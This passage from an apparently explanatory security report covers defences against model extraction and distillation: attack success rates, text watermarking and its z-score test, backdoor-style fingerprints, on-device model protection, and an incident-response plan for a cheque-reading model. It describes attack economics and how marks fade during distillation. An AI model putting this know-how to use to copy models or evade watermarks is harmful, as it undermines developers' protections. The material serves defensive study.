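These rates come from attacks that OpenAI chose, so they don't show how the model would fare against a method OpenAI hadn't thought of. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) describes the 54.0% and 0.2% as averages, which can hide one attack that works much better than the rest. A low rate also matters less when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt is one prompt, a million attempts would yield 540,000 traces at the old rate and 2,000 at the new one, and *s1* trained its student on only 1,000. The attacker would probably lose many accounts to bans before finishing, so defenders need to consider the success rate together with the speed of bans.

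### Marking outputs and models

A mark doesn't prevent copying, but it may help the developer to prove it later. In text, the usual method is a statistical watermark. A secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, differently at each position, and the model slightly favours the words in one half. Anyone with the key can count how many of a text's $n$ tokens, $g$, come from the favoured half, and calculate

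$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

Ordinary text gives a $z$ close to 0 and exceeds 4 only about once in 30,000 tests. If 600 of 1,000 tokens come from the favoured half, $z$ is 6.3, which is strong evidence of the watermark.

A student trained on watermarked text may pick up a weaker preference for the favoured words. If it uses them 51% of the time, the developer needs about 40,000 tokens of its output, or roughly twenty long answers, to reach a $z$ of 4. At 50.1%, the developer would need four million tokens. These figures assume that tokens are independent, which is only approximately true of real text. Watermarking also slightly distorts the choice of words in the answers honest customers receive. The watermark is weaker in computer code and exact calculations because they allow less choice of words.

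In the experiment with "tha", students stopped copying the teacher's habit when the teacher had little weight in training, which suggests that a mark can fade during distillation. A copier who mixes answers from several providers with other data would dilute each provider's mark in a similar way. But the students in that experiment were given the teacher's full probabilities, so a student given only text might copy less.

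A classifier's output has less room for a mark than generated text, since a label involves no choice of words. A developer can instead train the model to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then try those inputs on a suspected copy. This fingerprint is technically a backdoor. It should identify a stolen model file, but rare triggers usually disappear when someone distils a model on clean data, so the fingerprint is a poor test for distillation. The backdoor is also a weakness that an attacker might discover.

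The developer can avoid planting anything by checking whether the suspect repeats far more of the model's own mistakes than independently trained models do.

Before relying on any mark, a developer should distil their own model in several ways, with different amounts of outside data, and see when the mark disappears. They should also run the test on unrelated models to measure how often it wrongly identifies one as a distilled copy.

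### Models on customers' devices

A developer can't monitor or limit queries to a model that runs on a customer's phone, but can still make the model harder to extract and reduce what an attacker gains by extracting it.

**Encryption** stops people from copying the model by unpacking the app, and it slows the app only a little when it loads the model. But an attacker can still read the decrypted model from the phone's memory while the app is running.

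Secure hardware also protects the model in memory, but large models may run too slowly on it. Neither measure stops an attacker from querying the model and training a surrogate on its answers.

Updating the model shortens the useful life of an attack if the new model really differs from the old one. Retraining from a different random start may not be enough, because high-confidence adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained models. Before releasing an update, the developer should test it against attacks built for the old model.

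**Giving customers different models** could stop one extracted model from endangering all of them, but the same transfer problem limits the benefit. Different models are more useful for tracing leaks, because each version can carry its own fingerprint. However, the developer has to train and test every version, and two banks might get different readings of the same cheque.

The best protection for the cheque reader is to use the phone's model only for a provisional reading and make the final decision on the server with a different, more robust model. The fraudster can then practise on the phone's model but can't directly study the server's model. The extra step adds a short delay and requires a connection.

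### A plan for the day an attack is published

A company with a plan can respond in hours to an attack that might otherwise take weeks to contain. For the cheque reader, the plan could have these steps:

1. **Prepare before release.** Keep a replacement model ready, trained differently and tested against attacks on the first one. Record which version read each cheque, publish an address for security reports, and decide who may switch the service off.
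2. **Reproduce the attack** on the exact files in use, including older versions of the app. An attack on a research copy may not work on the product, and a small change may make it work better.
3. **Limit the damage without waiting for a new model.** The bank can send all cheques above a certain amount to a clerk, or all cheques on which the phone and the server disagree.
4. **Replace the model.** Change the server's copy first, since that takes effect at once. Then update the app, and after a set date refuse readings from old versions.
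5. **Search the records for earlier attacks.** Fraudsters may have used the method before anyone published it. Keeping images for this purpose creates a privacy risk, so the company should set a time limit on storage.
6. **Tell customers and other developers.** OpenAI believed that other companies' models had the same flaw and shared information about it with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum.
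7. **Add the attack to the tests** that every later version must pass.

Since a company can't recall public weights, it should test them more thoroughly before release than it would a hosted model.

### Matching measures to the form of release

| Measure | Downloadable weights | Inside an app or device | Hosted classifier | Hosted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training | The main protection against altered inputs | The main protection once someone extracts the model | Useful | Little evidence so far |
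| Labels, rounding or noise | No effect | No effect after extraction | Slows attacks that use probabilities | Slows attacks that use log-probabilities |
| Hidden or summarised reasoning | No effect | No effect after extraction | Not applicable | Reduces what a student learns |
| Outputs designed to harm students | Weak | Weak | Weak, and distorts confidence | Weak against capable attackers |
| Query limits and monitoring | Impossible | Only for requests to a server | Good against label-only searches, poor against transfer attacks | Useful if it connects accounts |
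| Watermarked text | Users can remove it | Attackers can remove it after extraction | Not applicable | Possible evidence of copying |
| Fingerprint in the model | Can identify copied files | Can trace a leak to one customer | Can identify a stolen file | Can identify a stolen file |
| Encryption and secure hardware | Not applicable | Delays extraction | Protects the file on the server | Protects the file on the server |
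| Replacing the model | New downloads only | After customers update | Immediate | Immediate |
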